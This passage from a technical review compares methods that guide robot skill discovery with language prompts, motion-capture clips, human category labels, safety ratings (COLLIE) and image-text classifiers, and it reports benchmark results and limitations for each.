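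Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, use a written prompt to decide which differences count. A hand-written program turns the state's numbers into a sentence, and a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) then describes the state in the way the prompt requests. Another model converts each description into a vector. The distance between two states, d_lang, is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, and it replaces METRA's limit of 1 on each step:

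‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ d_lang(s,s').

If two consecutive states have the same description, φ can't change between them and the agent gets no reward for the step. When prompts restricted Ant to the northern, southern, eastern or western half of the floor, it learned skills that mostly stayed in that half.

In a harder test, a robot arm started as far as possible from a cube. The prompt called for the distance between the arm and the cube until they touched, and then for how far the cube had moved. Over 200 random skills, the arm moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best method. LSD, CSD and METRA also moved the cube, while DIAYN and DADS did not. However, a person designing a reward for pushing would probably include the same two distances, so much of the gain may come from the information in the prompt rather than from the use of language.

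The prompts also reduced the variety of the skills. When the arm had to keep the cube in one half of the table, its skills didn't cover all of that half. Rho and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration, because pushing a cube far often requires changing how the arm touches it.

### Building the skill space from recorded motions

Most of the ways a humanoid with many joints can move are not useful. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* uses a humanoid controlled by 69 action values, on which METRA learned to move the arms, legs and head at random. The paper's method, RGSD, starts from 20 motion-capture clips of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the agent starts acting, an encoder learns to give each clip its own direction on a 16-dimensional sphere.

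To train the encoder, RGSD picks two states from one clip and further states from other clips. If u and v are the vectors for the matching pair and n_j are the vectors for the others, the loss is

−log [ exp(κu·v) / ( exp(κu·v) + Σ exp(κn_j·u) ) ],

where κ is a constant. The loss always falls as u·v rises, so at the minimum all states in a clip have the same vector. Training came very close to this, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99998 between a state's vector and its clip's average. The loss also pushes the vectors of different clips apart.

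The agent then learns to imitate the clips while discovering new skills, using one policy for both. Each episode starts from a random frame of a random clip.

- **Imitation (70% of episodes):** The skill label is the clip's average vector, z_m. The reward is κμ(s)·z_m plus a constant, where μ(s) is the encoder's vector for the current state. This is DIAYN's reward with the same type of discriminator as VISR. The episode ends if the body strays too far from the clip.
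- **Discovery (30% of episodes):** The label is a random direction, and the agent trains as in DIAYN. A second copy of the encoder serves as the discriminator and keeps learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the original.

Since all frames of a clip have nearly the same vector, the imitation reward alone gives the agent little incentive to go through them in order. Much of that incentive probably comes from the rule that ends the episode.

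RGSD builds on DIAYN rather than METRA because METRA does not reward repetitive motions, and adding a clock to the state did not solve this. Late in an episode, a small change of pose could cause a large change in φ, which exceeded METRA's limit on how far φ can move in one step and made training unstable.

The researchers scored each method by how much its motions differed from the clips, so lower is better. For running, DIAYN scored 132.0 and METRA 140.3, while ASE, an earlier imitation method, scored 11.3. For each of these methods, the researchers had tried 500 labels and kept the one that best matched each clip. The test favours methods that have seen the clips, but it shows that unguided discovery did not find anything close to ordinary running. RGSD followed the clips more accurately than Meta-Motivo, a newer imitation method, in four of the five categories, but Meta-Motivo's motions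 looked more natural in four.

RGSD also learned variations on the clips. Labels near the sidestepping clip produced sidesteps with different amounts of turning, and labels near a punching clip produced punches at new targets. In a later task, the humanoid had to reach goals in a 20 × 20 metre arena while moving backwards or sidestepping. The clips for these styles contained no turns, but RGSD reached the goals and kept the style. CALM, another imitation method, also reached the goals but ended up running forwards.

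The tests of new skills used labels close to a clip's vector. Most random directions on a 16-dimensional sphere are far from the vectors of all 20 clips, so the experiments do not show how useful the skills for those directions are. RGSD also has not yet learned to combine clips, for example to punch while walking.

### Comparisons or categories?

People can rate a motion they recognise even when no person or robot is able to perform it for a recording. In an earlier method, HaSD, people compare two short segments of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* argues that such comparisons become inefficient when people want several kinds of behaviour, such as running and jumping. In its method, SRSD, the person instead assigns each segment to a category or marks it irrelevant.

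A network learns to predict these categories. Part of each skill label specifies a category, and the agent's reward is

r = r_explore + r_diverse + w log p(category | s,a).

The first two terms reward visiting new states and making skills distinguishable, much as in CIC. The weight w starts at zero and grows as labels are added. SRSD divides its skills equally among the categories so that the skills don't all end up in the easiest one.

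A short calculation supports the argument against comparisons. Suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over 16 categories. A comparison about one chosen category is informative only if exactly one of its two segments belongs to that category. The paper puts the probability of this at 0.031 × 0.969, or about 3%. A category label is informative whenever the segment is relevant, which is 50% of the time. But that 50% covers all 16 categories together, and the chance that a label concerns any particular one is also about 3%. Category labels waste fewer questions, but the number needed still grows with the number of categories.

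The experiments support category labels. A point agent had to learn skills that reached between 2 and 16 sectors of a circular room. HaSD's coverage declined noticeably with four or more sectors, while SRSD covered them more evenly.

On simulated robots, SRSD usually did better than unguided methods such as CIC and ComSD. This is weaker evidence for guidance in general, because the categories were the test tasks and a program generated the labels from the tasks' rewards. The unguided methods did not have this information during pretraining. SRSD's advantage over HaSD, which did have human-style guidance, was clear only after fine-tuning.

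SRSD used 1,400 labels in the main robot experiments. With only 40, its scores fell, but it still beat ComSD before fine-tuning. Choosing what to label matters because untrained robots rarely do anything recognisable. On Hopper, only 2% of labels fell into a relevant category when segments were chosen at random. SRSD raised this to more than 50% by using its own predictions to select segments.

To test human labelling, the researchers themselves labelled 400 segments of the point agent's movement in about 20 minutes. At that rate, 1,400 labels would take a little over an hour, but these segments were shown as still images of a path, and judging a robot's gait would require video. The human labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, yet both produced skills that looked similar. In simulation, making 10% of the labels wrong did little harm to SRSD's skills, but when more than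 half were wrong, the skills were much worse before fine-tuning.

### COLLIE: spreading a few ratings over many states

*COLLIE*, published in June 2026, gets by with fewer ratings because it doesn't train a separate network to predict them. Its method, also called COLLIE, assumes that states a few steps apart usually deserve the same rating. METRA's φ already places such states close together, so COLLIE can estimate a state's rating from the nearest rated states in the space of φ. On Ant, training works as follows:

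1. Run METRA without guidance for 2,000 epochs of eight episodes each.
2. Every 1,000 epochs, draw 50 segments of 20 steps from the stored experience. Select the five whose states are furthest from those that already have ratings.
3. Ask a person to rate each segment as bad, neutral or good, and give all 20 of its states that rating. Stop after 40 segments.
4. For each state in a training batch, measure the distances in φ to the nearest bad, neutral and good states. Call these d₀, d₁ and d₂, and compute the weight

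w(s) = [exp(−d₁) + 2exp(−d₂)] / [exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)].

5. Update φ with METRA's objective, multiplying its main term by w(s) and leaving the limit on each step unchanged.
6. Update the policy on the reward w(s)[φ(s') − φ(s)]·z.

The weight w lies between 0 and 2. If the nearest bad state is 1 unit away, the nearest neutral state 3 and the nearest good state 5, then w is 0.15, so progress there earns 15% of METRA's usual reward. If the bad and good distances are swapped, w is 1.85. COLLIE also blends w with 1 early in training to introduce the guidance gradually. With the settings listed for Ant, however, this blending ends at epoch 2,000, when rating starts.

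A theorem in the paper bounds the error of these estimates. For example, if the best possible classifier would misjudge 10% of states, COLLIE's would misjudge at most 18.5%. But the theorem assumes that the ratings are drawn independently and that their number grows without limit. Forty segments chosen to be far apart meet neither condition, so the experiments are better evidence.

In the main experiments, a program gave the ratings using fixed rules. "North" allowed only a wedge-shaped area to the north, "Range" allowed a circle of radius 20, and "Holes" forbade four circular areas. "Right" allowed only the right-hand side of HalfCheetah's track. Quadruped and Humanoid learned from images, with 100 ratings each. The score is the number of safe cells visited minus the number of unsafe ones, averaged over five runs. The last column gives COLLIE's score when a hand-written rule replaced the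 estimated weights.

| Task | DIAYN | METRA | COLLIE | COLLIE with hand-written weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, North | −4 | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, Range | 4 | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, Holes | 4 | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| HalfCheetah, Right | 0 | −8 | 102 | 98 |
| Quadruped, North | −4 | −201 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid, Holes | 4 | 22 | 81 | 75 |

METRA had no information about which areas were forbidden, so its negative scores are unsurprising. DIAYN avoided them mainly by staying near the start.

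With fewer ratings, COLLIE scored lower and its results varied more. On Ant North, its score fell from 1,333 with 40 ratings to 1,036 with 20 and 801 with 10, and the standard deviation between runs rose from about 130 to about 650. Choosing segments at random instead of by distance cut the score on Ant Holes from 1,149 to 634. On the Range task, ratings from real people looking at drawings of the ant's path worked as well as the program's, with a score of 361. But these people knew the rule and could see the whole path, so their task was easier than judging whether a movement is safe.

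### What the guidance cost

In COLLIE, an agent can raise its score by visiting more safe cells or fewer unsafe ones. The paper also reports the share of visited cells that were safe, so we can estimate each count separately. METRA's ant visited roughly 2,400 cells. The table shows about how many of the visited cells were safe.

| Ant task | Safe cells with METRA | Safe cells with COLLIE |
|---|---|---|
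| North | 490 | 1,380 |
| Range | 570 | 470 |
| Holes | 1,780 | 1,280 |

Guidance greatly increased useful coverage when the safe area lay in one direction. With holes on all sides, the guided ant avoided most of the unsafe ground but also lost more than a quarter of the safe ground. Hand-written weights gave almost the same count, about 1,310, so inaccurate ratings can't be the main reason for this loss.

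The guided skills left "dead zones" behind the holes. METRA rewards progress in one direction for each label, so an ant that has gone around a hole earns more by continuing in that direction than by turning back into the space behind the hole. Increasing the label from two dimensions to four did not help. The researchers suggest adding a separate exploration reward.

An unguided set may also contain good skills already. In a later test, the ant earned reward for moving and a penalty of 20 per step in an unsafe area. On North, METRA's skills averaged −1,897 and COLLIE's averaged 1,054, but their best skills scored 1,249 and 1,460. On Holes, the best scores were even closer, at 1,193 and 1,252. For these two tasks, guidance mostly removed bad skills and improved the best ones only a little. Removing bad skills is still valuable on a real robot, where finding the best skill by trial could mean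 running the dangerous ones.

### Situations the examples did not cover

Guidance learned from examples can fail on behaviour missing from those examples. DoDont, a 2024 method, trains a classifier on videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour and uses it to guide METRA. In Yang and colleagues' cheetah test, the cheetah trained with DoDont still flipped over in more than 35% of episodes. The classifier had relied on the colour of the ground to tell the videos apart, and it gave high scores to unsafe postures that were not in the videos.

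Their own method, FoG, replaces the videos with a model that already connects images and text. FoG compares each camera image with the phrases "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over". If the second phrase fits better, FoG sets METRA's reward for that step to zero. Among the methods that learned to travel, FoG flipped least often, and it covered about as much ground as METRA. For robots with ordinary state inputs, a chatbot writes the rule as a short program, such as one that counts a body angle above 90 degrees as a flip. When people could easily write the rule themselves, as for forbidden areas, it worked better than FoG's image comparison.

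Even correct guidance does not guarantee safety. In a driving task with hazards, only 37% of the cells COLLIE visited were safe when it used hand-written weights, compared with 28% for METRA. One likely reason is that COLLIE and FoG both multiply METRA's reward by a number that is never negative. This can remove the reward for progress through a hazardous area but can't add a penalty, so the agent may still cross the area to collect reward on the other side.

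### Is this still unsupervised?

Klemsdal and colleagues acknowledge that using expert data makes their method no longer strictly unsupervised. Their expert had also trained on the task's reward, so someone had already written the reward that skill discovery was meant to make unnecessary. SRSD is even closer to ordinary training when its categories match the later tasks. COLLIE's ratings and the language prompts usually leave the agent more to discover, since they can restrict where it goes without specifying how it should move.

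Guidance also limits discovery to skills people can recognise. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* acknowledges that SRSD learns only skills meaningful to humans, and describes this as desirable for keeping behaviour aligned with what people want. But people could mark a useful gait as irrelevant if nobody has a name for it.

All the guided experiments above took place in simulation. On real robots, the human input has often been simpler. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, which used the Unitree A1, split the observations among three discriminators and penalised rough movement. The researchers also varied friction, mass, motor torque and delays during training to prepare the policy for the real robot. They did not report how far the real robot travelled or how often it fell. In future work, they want to rely less on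 expert knowledge.
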